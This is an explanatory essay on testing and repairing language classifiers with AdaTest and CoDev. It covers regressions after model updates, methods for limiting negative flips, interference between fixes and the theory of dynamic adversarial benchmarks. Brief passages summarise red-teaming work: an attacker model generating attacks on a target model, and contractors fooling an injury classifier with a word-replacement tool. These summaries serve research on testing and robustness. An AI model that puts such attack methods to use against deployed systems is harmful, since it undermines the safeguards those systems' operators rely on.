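The experiment had no second round of training to find and correct the damage from the first, and it covered a whole task instead of a few chosen topics. AdaTest's data, by contrast, improved accuracy on PAWS and DynaSent. Using several rounds and well-chosen contrasting tests could explain the different results, but nobody has tested that directly.

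### Regressions in newer models

Studies since 2025 have found the same pattern in much larger models. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that, after further training, a model could fail between 6.1 and 16 per cent of the questions its base model had answered correctly, even though overall performance improved.

Sheng and Lu compared successive versions of openly available models with seven to nine billion parameters. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the older versions solved between 43 and 125 problems, and the newer ones failed 10 to 17 of those, a loss of at least 8 per cent. The losses weren't limited to the problems the old model was least confident about, so a team can't check only borderline cases.

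In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) asked successive models to grade how well a passage answers a search query. When they replaced Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with version 3.5, agreement with human graders rose on both of their datasets, but they measured a regression rate of 5.7 per cent. The effect of an update could depend on the prompt. On one dataset, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini lowered exact agreement from 55.8 to 35.6 per cent under one prompt and raised it from 39.0 to 45.1 per cent under another.

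A model can lose a behavior completely in one version and regain it in a later one. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's Claude Haiku models kept doctests (short usage examples that also serve as tests) in Python code. Haiku 3 kept all of them, Haiku 3.5 deleted all of them, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all again.

Side effects also vary between model families. *CapTrack* (2026) measured what models lost after fine-tuning on legal text. One measure, response coverage, fell by 0.9 per cent in Qwen models, 14.1 per cent in Llama models and 18.5 per cent in Gemma models. A repair method that was harmless on one model therefore needs to be checked again when used on another.

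Most of these changes were new releases or long training runs rather than repairs with 50 tests, so their regression rates don't predict what a small fix will do. But the results show that the newer, more capable models still get some questions wrong that earlier versions answered correctly, even when their average score improves.

### What to check after each fix

No single set of tests can detect all these kinds of damage. A reasonable check after each fix has five parts:

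| Check | Damage it can detect | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A frozen suite that never enters the training data | Regressions in known topics | Topics nobody has written |
| New tests close to the fix | A repair that works only on the training sentences | Damage to distant topics |
| Contrasting cases with a different correct answer | A shortcut such as "anything about immigration is neutral" | Shortcuts the contrasts don't cover |
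| The original validation data | Damage to the ordinary task | Rare kinds of input |
| Labelled data from another source | Dependence on quirks of the original data | Whatever that source also lacks |

Keeping the suite frozen takes the most discipline, because AdaTest encourages people to train on the test tree. A team can set aside some of the tests in each topic before the first fix and never train on them. Near-copies of a test have to stay on the same side of the split, or the model will in effect have trained on the held-out tests.

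*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a small set of tests, covering core uses and past failures, that runs automatically whenever the model, the prompt or the document collection changes. For models that write free text, the tests check whether each answer still meets its requirements, since the exact wording will differ.

The tester gets the new tests and the contrasting cases by running the testing loop again. In the immigration example, the tester asks the language model for other neutral statements about legal status, and for clearly negative and clearly positive statements about immigration. The tester should keep the tests that pass as well as those that fail, so that the next fix can be checked against them.

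A team should list and read the negative flips in both the validation data and the outside data, even if accuracy has risen. Some will turn out to be wrong labels. Others may be so serious that one is enough to stop a release. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti and Oyinloye (2026) propose sorting tests by kind of risk and setting a minimum standard for each kind, so that good results on one kind can't make up for failing another. In their exploratory trials, these targeted tests found regressions that overall scores had missed. They also warn that providers sometimes change hosted models without announcing a new version, so a team using one has to repeat the checks even if it has changed nothing itself.

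### Ways to limit the damage

Mixing original data into the training set, as AdaTest does, is the simplest protection. A team can also penalise the new model for departing from the old one where the old one was right. Yan and colleagues call their version *focal distillation*:

L = L_labels + Σ [α + β · r(x)] · D(x)

L_labels is the ordinary training error. D(x) measures how far the new model's output for example x is from the old model's. r(x) is 1 if the old model classified x correctly and 0 if it didn't. α and β set the strength of the penalty. If α is zero, the penalty doesn't apply to the failing tests, so it doesn't work directly against the repair. A penalty that treats all examples alike would also preserve the old model's mistakes.

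Yan and colleagues trained the same kind of image classifier with and without the penalty. The penalty cut the negative flip rate from 6.44 to 2.35 per cent and raised the error rate only from 30.29 to 30.47 per cent. Giving more weight to the examples that the old model had classified correctly was much less effective. It reduced the negative flip rate to 5.72 per cent on this dataset and raised it from 7.77 to 11.07 per cent on another. They explain that a weight large enough to have an effect tends to make the model memorise those examples.

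Xie and colleagues found that a similar penalty reduced negative flips in their language tasks by about a third on average. Averaged over ten kinds of CheckList test, it lowered the negative flip rate from 38.2 to 20.3 per cent. Combining the votes of five models worked better than the penalty when the old and new models were of the same type, but it requires running all five for every answer. To run only one model per answer, developers can train 20 models with different seeds and keep the one whose answers conflict least with the others'. On a small paraphrase dataset, this lowered the average negative flip rate from 4.30 to 2.79 per cent, but it didn't help on the CheckList tests.

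Another method changes the weights after training. Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, fine-tune a model as usual and then take a weighted average of its weights before and after:

θ_patched = (1 − α) · θ_old + α · θ_fine-tuned

Here α is a mixing coefficient, unrelated to the α above. Setting α = 0 gives the old model, and α = 1 gives the fully fine-tuned one. Since averaging requires no further training, a team can test mixtures at several values, such as 0.1 and 0.2. Ilharco and colleagues choose the value with the best average accuracy on held-out data from the new task and from a task the model already did well. A team mainly worried about regressions could instead take the largest α that keeps negative flips below a limit. It should choose α using data outside the frozen suite, so that the suite remains an independent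 check.

Ilharco and colleagues tested this on CLIP, using nine image tasks on which it did badly. Accuracy on these tasks rose by 15 to 60 points, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one point. The method worked better on larger models. When they patched the tasks one after another, the model still forgot some of what it had learned, but much less than without averaging. Each task was a whole dataset with plenty of training images, and they measured average accuracy instead of checking which individual answers flipped, so the result may not carry over to a topic with 50 tests.

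The method also depends on averaging a model with its own fine-tuned copy. Averaging two different models is riskier. *ReCatcher* (2025) found that merging a programming model with a general-purpose one worsened measures such as code correctness by up to 18 per cent.

For models that write text, the source of the training answers matters as well. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that forgetting depends on how far fine-tuning moves the model's predictions on the new task away from the original ones. Training on the model's own answers moves its predictions less. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also identifies such data as the main reason reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. A correct answer in someone else's style can do damage because the model learns the style along with the content, as *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows for a simple mathematical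 model of classification.

Instead of writing a new answer, a tester can ask the target model for several and train it on a correct one. If the model never gets it right, someone still has to supply the answer. The same idea works for old data. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes adding examples from earlier tasks to the training data, paired with the model's own answers. In the hardest case, performance on earlier tasks fell by 13.93 points without any old data, by 2.29 with 1 per cent of it and by 0.65 with 10 per cent. With low-scoring answers, the method did worse than reusing the original answers, so the model's answers need checking before training.

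If a fix is valuable but causes regressions, a team can keep both versions and send risky inputs to the old one. Sheng and Lu tried to identify those inputs from signals such as the new model's confidence and how much its answer differed from the old model's. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the versions helped more often with code and harder mathematics. No signal was best for every update, so a team would have to test the choice on its own negative flips. It would also have to pay to keep two models running.

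## Combining several fixes with local and global models

A fix that works on its own can stop working when a team adds another. Suppose one person teaches a sentiment classifier that sentences like "I love X" are positive. Someone else then adds many neutral sentences, such as "I'm Muslim", to teach it that mentioning a religion does not express sentiment. If the classifier learns that every sentence about religion is neutral, it will label "I love Islam" neutral, which breaks the first fix. Both people labeled their sentences correctly, and neither had much reason to write tests about the other's subject.

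Khani and Ribeiro, in *Collaborative Alignment of NLP models*, use this example to explain *interference*, where training on one concept causes errors on another or on the original task. (This is the 2023 conference version of the CoDev paper. It calls the method CoAlign, but the procedure is the same.) They distinguish interference from literal disagreement, where two people want different labels for the same sentence. CoDev deals only with interference. For a model with k concepts, it tries to minimise the average error

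(1 / (k + 1)) · Σᵢ P[f̂(x) ≠ f(x)]

Here f̂(x) is the model's answer, f(x) is the right answer, and the sum runs over the original task and the k concepts, with x drawn from each in turn. The average gives each concept as much weight as the original task, so with nine concepts the original task makes up a tenth of the average.

Different people's tests can still interfere with each other when they are combined into one training set. Khani and Ribeiro imagine a world where only bananas are yellow, so a model can recognise them by colour alone. If someone then adds corn, the model has to learn what else distinguishes a banana, which it may not be able to do from the existing pictures of bananas. This interference is useful because it reveals a shortcut that no test about bananas would have exposed.

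### A local model for each concept

CoDev trains a small *local model* only on examples of one concept. The *global model* is the target model, which learns from the original data and all the concepts. A local model needs few examples because the right answers within one concept usually follow a simpler rule than the answers to the whole task. If the two models disagree about a sentence within the concept, at least one is wrong, and a person can judge which.

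AdaTest's failure score compares the target model's answer with an expectation the user set in advance. CoDev compares it with the local model's prediction, which can differ from sentence to sentence. If all the initial examples have one label, the two scores are nearly the same at first, because a local model trained only on neutral sentences will answer "neutral" to everything. Once the user has labelled some sentences differently, the local model can also predict where the answer should change.

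Khani and Ribeiro give the procedure in Algorithm 1, which is seven lines of pseudocode. In it, D₀ is the original data, D₁ to Dᵢ₋₁ are the examples for earlier concepts, and Dᵢ holds the user's first few examples of the new concept.

1. Train the local model f̂ᵢ on Dᵢ, and the global model f̂ on everything except Dᵢ.
2. Begin a round.
3. Do the next two steps L times.
4. Give GPT-3 a prompt made of examples from Dᵢ, choosing each with a probability proportional to the disagreement |f̂(x) − f̂ᵢ(x)|.
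5. From the new sentences, select b in the same way. The user rejects those outside the concept and labels the others, which go into Dᵢ.
6. Update the local model on Dᵢ and the global model on all the data, now including Dᵢ.
7. If Dᵢ grew during this round, return to step 2. Otherwise stop, and keep Dᵢ.

If the global model gives a sentence a 0.9 probability of being negative and the local model gives it 0.2, the disagreement is 0.7. That sentence is seven times as likely to be selected as one with a disagreement of 0.1. In practice, the updates in step 6 continue from the previous checkpoint, so the user doesn't have to wait for training from scratch.

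The global model can help reveal shortcuts in step 1 because it hasn't been trained on the new examples. In AdaTest's immigration example, the shortcut "anything about immigration is neutral" appeared only after the first fix. A local model trained on the same neutral statements would learn that shortcut at once, but the unrepaired global model would probably still label "I oppose the Muslim ban" negative. Because the two models would disagree, CoDev could show the user this sentence before the first fix. If GPT-3 doesn't generate a similar sentence in time, both models may learn the shortcut and give the same wrong answer.

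Khani and Ribeiro call this *false agreement*. To catch it, CoDev sometimes also selects sentences on which the models agree, but less often as the local model improves. Other concepts also help, because a shortcut that two models share is unlikely to match the predictions of every other local model. A team with only one or two concepts gets little of this protection.

After finishing a concept, CoDev reruns the algorithm for each earlier concept and requests labels only if the global model now disagrees with that concept's local model. This extends the frozen test suite from the previous section, because a local model can predict labels for sentences that nobody has labelled. Those predictions can be wrong, so a person still has to check whether a disagreement is a regression.

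The automated part of this work grows quickly. Adding 100 concepts one at a time requires at least 4,950 rechecks of earlier concepts (0 + 1 + … + 99), although many may need no human labels. Khani and Ribeiro are not quite consistent about who provides the labels. Their main text makes the person who adds a concept responsible for not breaking the others. In a diagram in the conference version, the system instead requests more data from the owner of the damaged concept, which works only if that person is still available.

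CoDev treats the original task as one more concept and keeps the original model f̂₀ as that concept's local model. The original dataset is often too large to include in every update, so CoDev selects the examples on which f̂₀ and the current global model disagree most. AdaTest also mixes in original data, but doesn't select the examples that the latest fix has affected.

### A worked example with three numbers

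A small linear model lets us follow a collision exactly. Each input is a list of three numbers. The model multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. If several sets of weights fit the training data, it uses the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

The concept consists of inputs whose first two numbers are equal. The user has labelled one of them, [1, 1, 0], with the value 2. The smallest weights that fit are [1, 1, 0], since 1 + 1 = 2, and these are the local model's weights.

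The original data also contain one point, [0, 1, 1], with the label 2. The smallest weights that fit both points are a combination of the points themselves, a · [1, 1, 0] + b · [0, 1, 1], with

2a + b = 2

a + 2b = 2

so a = b = 2/3, and the global weights are [2/3, 4/3, 2/3]. This model gets both training points right. But its third weight is no longer zero, so it disagrees with the local model about [0, 0, 1], an input within the concept that nobody has labelled. When the user labels that input 0, only one set of weights fits all three points:

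| Training points | Weights | Prediction for [0, 0, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Concept only (local model) | [1, 1, 0] | 0 |
| Original only | [0, 1, 1] | 1 |
| Both (global model) | [2/3, 4/3, 2/3] | 2/3 |
| Both, with [0, 0, 1] labelled 0 | [0, 2, 0] | 0 |

The local and final global weights still differ, but the two models give the same answer whenever the first two numbers are equal. Those inputs make up the whole concept, so the models have converged on it. If the user had given [0, 0, 1] a different label, such as 3, the local model would also have been wrong, and that one label would have corrected both models.

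Khani and Ribeiro's Proposition 1 limits the number of disagreements a user has to settle. It concerns *directions*, meaning independent ways in which inputs can vary, such as a change in the third number alone. The proposition assumes that the right answer doesn't depend on any direction within the concept that its examples haven't covered. Such a direction causes no disagreement if the original data don't overlap with it at all, because both models then ignore it. It causes none if the original data cover it fully, either, because the global model has already learned that it doesn't matter. The limit counts the directions in between, which overlap with the original data without being settled by them:

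dim( proj_S₀ ( U ∩ (U ∩ S₀)^⊥ ) )

U contains the concept's uncovered directions, and S₀ contains the directions covered by the original data. ⊥ marks the directions at right angles to a set, proj_S₀ is the projection onto S₀, and dim counts independent directions. In the example, U consists of the multiples of [0, 0, 1], and S₀ of the multiples of [0, 1, 1]. They share only the zero vector, so no directions are removed from U. The projection of [0, 0, 1] onto S₀ is [0, 1/2, 1/2], and its multiples form a single line, so the limit is one disagreement, the number required in the example.

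With more features, this limit can be too low. Suppose each input has a fourth number, which is 0 in both training points but can vary within the concept. The fourth direction doesn't overlap with the original data, so the limit is still 1. If the first disagreement the user sees is [0, 0, 1, 1], with the correct label 0, the smallest weights that fit are [1/2, 3/2, 1/2, −1/2]. The third and fourth weights cancel out at this point, but the global model still predicts 1/2 for [0, 0, 1, 0], where the right answer is 0, so the user has to label a second point.

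A safer limit is the total number of uncovered directions in the concept, which is two here. Both models fit all of the concept's labelled points and therefore agree on every combination of them, so each new disagreement must add a direction.

Proposition 2 extends the count to several concepts. It compares each concept with all the others, including directions that their users haven't labelled yet, and the count is still finite. So, at least in this setting, users can't keep breaking one another's concepts forever.

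This setting leaves out most of the practical difficulties. "No noise" means every label is right and both models fit all of them exactly. A neural network doesn't assign one fixed weight to each direction, so agreement on some sentences doesn't guarantee agreement on combinations of them. The propositions also don't cover how long GPT-3 takes to find a disagreement. Khani and Ribeiro call the theory limited and intend it to give a first idea of why interference occurs.

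### Comparing CoDev with AdaTest

The six repaired topics in which Khani and Ribeiro found about five further kinds of bug each belonged to the duplicate-question model. Before any repair, this kind of model answered 92.2 per cent of the ordinary validation pairs correctly, but its accuracy on the six topics ranged from 0 to 61 per cent. The further bugs included errors in both directions:

| Pair of questions | Right answer | Repaired model |
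|---|---|---|
| How to become "a mysterious person" / "someone with no mystery" | different | duplicate |
| How to become "a blind person" / "someone who has lost his (physical) vision" | duplicate | different |
| "Is he an artist?" / "Is he an artist among other people?" | duplicate | different |
| Is Joe Bennett "a famous court case" / "a famous American court case" | different | duplicate |

The first pair fits a shortcut in which a quality and a negated phrase always match. The second is a case of *overfitting*, where the model has learned the training sentences but not the wider concept. The third and fourth pairs come from a topic about added words that change a question's meaning. The model treated a harmless addition as important and missed one that changed the meaning.

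They measured interference on two pairs of concepts that seemed likely to conflict. For each method and each pair, they trained one model on the original concept's data and another on the data for both concepts. They then generated new sentences from the original concept and labelled 50 on which the two models disagreed. They counted a sentence as broken if adding the second concept turned a right answer into a wrong one, and as fixed if it did the reverse.

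| Original concept | Added concept | Data from | Broken | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "X" means "not the opposite of X" | Modifiers change a question's meaning | CoDev | 7 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| | | AdaTest | 24 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Synonyms mean the same | "Less X" means "more of the opposite" | CoDev | 9 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| | | AdaTest | 18 of 50 | 18 of 50 |

The first pair is harder to combine because the original concept requires the model to accept questions with different words as duplicates, while the added one teaches it that a single extra word can make two questions different. With CoDev's data, adding the second concept still caused errors on slightly more sentences than it corrected. In the second pair, both concepts involve words with related meanings, and adding one improved the model's performance on the other more often than it worsened it.

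All 50 sentences came from the region where the models disagreed, so these aren't overall error rates. If two models disagree on 2 per cent of new sentences, 24 broken sentences out of 50 mean that the second concept broke about 1 per cent of all sentences. The paper doesn't report how often the models disagreed, and the ranking depends on it. CoDev's advantage would disappear if its two models disagreed about 3.4 times as often as AdaTest's in the first pair, or twice as often in the second.

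The counts also leave out many discarded sentences. The task has only two possible answers, so when two models disagree and the right answer is clear, the sentence must be either broken or fixed. In the first pair, only 12 of CoDev's 50 sentences and 26 of AdaTest's were broken or fixed. The rest were presumably invalid, outside the concept or unclear, since Khani and Ribeiro say they disregarded such cases. Among the clear cases, the second concept broke 7 of 12 with CoDev's data and 24 of 26 with AdaTest's. CoDev still does better, but 12 sentences is a small sample for a comparison.

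A bigger problem is that CoDev probably used more labels than AdaTest. It started from AdaTest's finished data, an average of about 42 tests per topic, and added more, though Khani and Ribeiro don't report how many. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the extra human work. A fair comparison would have had AdaTest's users label the same number of additional tests. This might not have helped much, because they had stopped when failures became hard to find, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of local models from the effect of labelling for longer.

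### Starting from biased examples

The first examples in a concept can mislead the local model badly. To test this, Khani and Ribeiro used Amazon reviews containing "battery life" or "my skin" and biased the sample so that every battery review was positive and every skin review negative. They gave CoDev ten of these reviews and ran it for five rounds, adding ten examples in each. For comparison, they trained the same base model on an equal number of biased reviews chosen at random.

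| Training | Accuracy on biased reviews (%) | Accuracy on all battery and skin reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.7 | 82.6 |
| Randomly chosen biased reviews | 98.6 | 80.7 |
| CoDev | 94.9 | 94.5 |

Training on the random reviews taught the model the shortcut, which works almost perfectly as long as the bias holds. With CoDev, the local model learned the shortcut too, but the base model had learned about sentiment from other reviews. The two therefore disagreed on complaints about batteries and praise for skin products. GPT-3 began to write such sentences, and this time the global model exposed an error in the local one.

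Another classifier supplied the labels in place of a person. It had been trained on the whole Amazon dataset and was 98.6 per cent accurate on held-out reviews, but it may have been less accurate on sentences written by GPT-3. Its labels also didn't vary with fatigue or changing standards, as a person's might. The comparison favours CoDev too, because the random selection contained no counterexamples. A method that simply asked GPT-3 for varied reviews might also have escaped the bias. The result is good evidence that CoDev can recover from a bad start, but weaker evidence that local models make the recovery possible.

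In another set of experiments, Khani and Ribeiro tested the disagreement score by itself, using it to choose existing sentences for labelling instead of writing new ones. They compared it with random selection and with *uncertainty sampling*, a standard method that picks the examples for which the model's predictions are least certain. One task was natural language inference, with a concept covering statements such as "All cats like tuna", which implies that all small cats like tuna. The base model was 93.5 per cent accurate on its ordinary data but only 23.5 per cent on this concept. Selecting by disagreement raised accuracy on the concept with fewer labels than either alternative, and accuracy on the ordinary data stayed constant.

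When the model learned several concepts at once, the advantage was small:

| Accuracy (%) after selecting by | Disagreement | Uncertainty | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, average of two concepts | 91.9 | 91.6 | 89.6 |
| Inference, weaker concept | 90.7 | 90.6 | 87.7 |
| Amazon reviews, average of four concepts | 88.2 | 87.9 | 87.6 |
| Amazon reviews, weakest concept | 86.0 | 85.9 | 85.3 |

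These figures are averages over ten runs, but the paper gives no margins of error, and disagreement beat uncertainty by at most 0.3 points. Uncertainty sampling needs only the target model, so a team that already has plenty of unlabelled sentences from real use could try it first, although the method tends to miss errors the model makes confidently.

### When people want different answers

Only the four participants in a pilot study used CoDev as intended. One was a computer scientist, and the other three knew nothing about AI. Each chose a concept in sentiment or toxicity and worked on it for five to seven rounds. All four felt that the model had come closer to what they wanted, but Khani and Ribeiro didn't measure accuracy or include a comparison group.

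One participant worked on sentiment in sentences about Islam. The global model agreed with all of this person's first examples. In the first round of suggestions, however, the global model wrongly labelled "Alice practices Islam daily" negative, and the local model labelled "Alice is a radical Islamist" neutral, which the participant considered wrong. Later suggestions were harder, such as "Alice prays for ISIS". Eventually the participant could no longer say what the right label was, and the same thing happened to the other three participants. Khani and Ribeiro take this as a sign that the models had learned the clear cases. It also means that the loop can reach a point where more labelling adds guesses to the training data.

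Two people may also settle such cases differently. The finite limit in Proposition 2 then no longer applies, because it requires a single right answer for each sentence. Suppose one user labels "I oppose the Muslim ban" negative, because the classifier is meant to detect opposition, and another labels it neutral. Whatever the global model answers, it will disagree with one of their local models. CoDev then asks that user for labels, the user repeats the earlier judgment, and the next update may make the global model disagree with the other user's local model. Followed literally, the procedure could continue until one user has added enough copies of their label to outweigh the other's.

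A team can recognise this situation because the same sentence, or a very similar one, repeatedly gets opposite labels. More data can't resolve the disagreement. Khani and Ribeiro suggest discussion, voting or a model that represents several views, but they don't build any of these. Narrowing the concepts may also help if the two users have different applications in mind, but if they share a single classifier, someone still has to decide which application takes priority.

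CoDev also has no protection against a user who deliberately teaches the model something harmful. The recheck could then report every later correction as damage to the harmful concept. Somebody therefore has to approve a concept before its local model is used to check other users' fixes.

### Later attempts to combine repairs

Several studies since 2025 have combined repairs in newer models. These studies don't use CoDev's local models, so they provide evidence about the problem rather than about CoDev's solution to it.

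*A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs* (2025) describes a case where fixing one error caused another in the same line of code. A code-generating model had written "script" where the correct command contained "job". Two repair methods corrected that word, but they also made the model write "job" earlier in the line, where it didn't belong. Repairing several errors together worked better than repairing them one at a time, although the paper describes choosing weights for the different errors as tricky.

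The same trade-off appears when developers change an AI agent's reusable skills. *Trace2Skill* (2026) examined patches to such skills for spreadsheet tasks. One patch fixed 57 failing tasks but broke 21 passing ones, and another fixed 26 but broke 46. Most of the fixed tasks were related to the patch, while most of the broken ones were not. Accuracy levelled off because gains and losses offset each other, even though the procedure always chose the patch that looked best on its own. This is a reason to evaluate each new fix in a test-and-fix loop together with the existing ones before accepting it.

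Training each fix separately and merging the results does not always prevent collisions. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) merged patches for toxicity, bias and a third safety risk. The merged model gave toxic output in 99 per cent of cases, no better than before the repair. On the third risk its safety rate was 8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the unrepaired model. Training on the risks one after another raised the safety rate on the third risk to 94 per cent, but undid most of the toxicity repair. The toxicity patch alone had reduced the toxic rate to 43 per cent, but the rate rose to 85 per cent after the later stages. CoDev also trains a separate model for each concept, but instead of merging these models, it uses them only to find where the one shared model needs more data.

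Successive repairs don't always cause that much damage. *RESCUE* (2026) repaired five error patterns one after another, each time starting from the last repaired version, and tested all five after each repair. It also compared the final models with the originals on public benchmarks. Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with eight billion parameters, kept its scores on two mathematics benchmarks, and its average on a group of other tests fell only from 66.63 to 66.25 per cent. Two scores in that group rose by two points each, while two others fell by three and four points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of similar size, gained three points on one mathematics benchmark but fell from 48 to 42 per cent on the other.

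## How many rounds and how much labelling it takes

Ribeiro and Lundberg stopped working on a topic when finding failures became "qualitatively difficult". This took an average of 2.83 rounds for the duplicate-question model and 3.83 for the sentiment model. So few rounds make the loop attractive, but failures that were harder to find may have remained.

Someone who asks whether the loop converges may also want to know whether the error rate on fresh tests has stopped falling, or whether the model now handles the whole topic correctly. A tester who finds no new failures may have missed some, and an error rate can level off at 15 per cent, so neither result proves that the model has learned the topic.

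### When a search finds nothing more

The duplicate-question topics show this most clearly. Khani and Ribeiro found about five more kinds of bug in each topic after AdaTest's testers had stopped. Ribeiro and Lundberg report a similar result for a product team's model that matches text with videos. The model had already gone through several external reviews by people trying to make it fail, but one short AdaTest session revealed gender bias and related problems that were new to the team.

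A search can also stop finding new failures because the generator has become repetitive. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), a language model wrote 16 attacks on a target model for each of 96 kinds of behaviour, and then trained on the results. Over 24 repetitions, its attacks became less varied even when the target model didn't change. From the first repetition on, the successful attacks were less varied than the valid attacks as a whole. Each condition used the same single random seed, so the size of the effect is uncertain. AdaTest doesn't train its generator, but it fills the prompt with high-scoring tests, which favours successful tests in much the same way.

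Before stopping, it is worth changing the search, for example by bringing in a second tester or having the same tester start from different examples. If more failures turn up within minutes, the first search ended only because the tester had run out of ideas.

### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

AdaTest's repairs lasted three or four rounds, too few to show whether errors keep falling. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds of a related procedure in which people wrote all the examples. The task was natural language inference, so crowdworkers wrote sentences that either followed from a given paragraph or didn't. They worked from only ten paragraphs, which made many rounds feasible.

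One group of workers saw a RoBERTa-Large model's answers and earned a bonus for each sentence that fooled it. After each round of 550 sentences, Wallace and colleagues trained this model on everything collected so far. A second group tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third wrote sentences without seeing any model. Other workers checked all the labels. The final test was about 1,000 sentences that researchers had written about the same paragraphs without trying to fool a model.

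For the first four rounds, the ordinary sentences produced the most accurate model. But the sentences written against the updated model did best in the long run, leading to 26 per cent fewer errors than the ordinary ones after 20 rounds. This fits Ribeiro and Lundberg's observation that early rounds often fail to improve overall performance.

Workers also fooled the updated model less and less often, although their sentences became longer and grammatically more complex. They fooled the unchanged model at a roughly constant rate, so the decline probably came from better training rather than from workers getting tired.

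Wallace and colleagues stopped at 20 rounds because accuracy on their validation data was beginning to level off. By then, the best model, trained on about 700 checked sentences per paragraph, reached 84.4 per cent on the researchers' test, while people averaged 93.2 per cent. More rounds of the same kind would probably have raised accuracy only slowly.

An AdaTest topic needs far fewer examples, partly because it is narrower. A topic such as "more X means less of the opposite" has one rule to learn, whereas a paragraph supports many kinds of inference. The 20 rounds brought no clear gain outside the ten paragraphs. On two other inference datasets, the final models did about as well as the starting model.

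### Why further rounds can stop helping

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked how much progress such a procedure can guarantee. In their mathematical model, each round has three steps:

1. Train a new classifier on the current data, leaving an error of at most ε on those data.
2. Let people find all the inputs in the topic that this classifier gets wrong.
3. Mix those failures with the original data and the failures from earlier rounds, giving each part equal weight.

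The last step after all the rounds is a majority vote among the classifiers. Shirali and colleagues show that three rounds are enough for a large improvement. The following argument covers the simple case where the original data are representative of the topic.

The first classifier is wrong on at most a share ε of inputs. The second one trains on two equal parts, the original data and the first classifier's failures. Its error is at most ε overall, so it can't exceed 2ε on either part. Both classifiers are therefore wrong together on at most ε · 2ε of all inputs. The third classifier trains on three parts and can be wrong on at most 3ε of each. A majority vote fails only where at least two of the three are wrong:

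error of the vote ≤ (ε · 2ε) + (ε · 3ε) + (2ε · 3ε) = 11ε²

If ε is 5 per cent, the vote is wrong on at most 2.75 per cent of inputs. If ε is 10 per cent, the limit is 11 per cent, which is no better than the first classifier alone. The guarantee is useful only when ε is below about 9 per cent.

Further rounds may add little because every classifier can repeat the same small mistake. Suppose the permitted error, ε, is 10 per cent and 20 classifiers are all wrong about the same 0.25 per cent of inputs. Each also gets another 4.75 per cent wrong, which all the others get right. People find a large new group of failures every round, so the work looks productive. But the shared mistake makes up only 5 per cent of each batch of failures, so the next classifier can repeat it, get the rest of the old batches right, and stay within ε. The majority vote therefore gets the same 0.25 per cent of inputs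 wrong after every round.

Shirali and colleagues prove that a bad case of this kind exists for any number of rounds and any way of weighting the data, with a final error of at least ε²/8. They base their statement that progress can stall after three rounds on this result. A fourth round may still help a lot, because with ε at 5 per cent, the guarantee after three rounds is 2.75 per cent and the worst-case floor is about 0.03 per cent. The proof doesn't show how often such bad cases occur.

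One study simulated long series of rounds with small neural networks, 100 times on an image task and 50 times on an inference task. It first removed all examples that a base classifier got wrong, so zero error was possible, but the error of the majority votes levelled off above zero. In the image task, the error after four rounds was almost no help in predicting the error after 25, so a team can't safely assume that early progress will continue.

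These results apply only partly to AdaTest. A large model can usually learn a few dozen tests perfectly, which makes ε zero on them. In that case the theory predicts much better results, because no classifier repeats a mistake that people have already found, and a vote of three classifiers is always right. But this holds only if people find every failure in each round, and AdaTest's users accepted about 15 tests per round. AdaTest is therefore more likely to be limited by finding failures than by training on them. It also keeps only the latest model instead of letting several vote.

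The theory suggests that teams on larger projects should check the error on each batch or topic separately, since the average could hide a batch that the model has forgotten. With nine batches of failures plus the original data, each part makes up a tenth of the mixture, so a model with a training error of 10 per cent could have forgotten an entire batch.

### Running out of clear cases

Disputed labels can make a model seem to have more failures left to fix than it does. Suppose a topic has 960 clear inputs and 40 on which people's labels are as random as a coin toss. A model that gets 99 per cent of the clear inputs right makes about 10 real errors, and it also disagrees with the label on about 20 of the disputed inputs. The disputed inputs are 4 per cent of the total but produce about two thirds of the apparent failures.

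Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the share of randomly labelled inputs is larger than ε, these inputs come to make up a substantial share of the training data as failures accumulate. Classifiers trained on such data can get worse on the clear cases. Participants in CoDev's pilot reached a similar point, where they could no longer decide how to label the sentences they saw.

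If a tester marks most of the new failures "not sure", another round is likely to train the model on guesses. The sensible next step is to decide what the rule should be or stop. This signal is imperfect because there may be clear failures in areas the tester hasn't checked.

### How long it takes to find the next failure

Testers can measure how hard failures are to find by recording how long it takes them to find each one. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) did this in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*. Their classifier received three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth, and had to reject the fourth if it introduced a physical injury.

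The researchers attacked and retrained the classifier three times. First, contractors wrote stories containing injuries that the classifier missed. Next, GPT-3 paraphrased those examples. Finally, contractors rewrote stories with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's injury score.

| Measure | Before the three rounds | After them |
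|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in a random sample | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Judging by the search times, the classifier had become about twice as hard to fool, but the random sample showed no change. These results are compatible because the original classifier missed so few injuries in ordinary stories that the sample had almost no room to show an improvement. Contractors could still find a failure in less than half an hour because they were free to write stories that hardly ever occur in the sample.

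The random sample also required more than 200,000 judgments, because Ziegler and colleagues had two people label each of its 100,033 continuations and a third settle disagreements. On that sample, the best of their four classifiers missed only one fewer injury than the worst.

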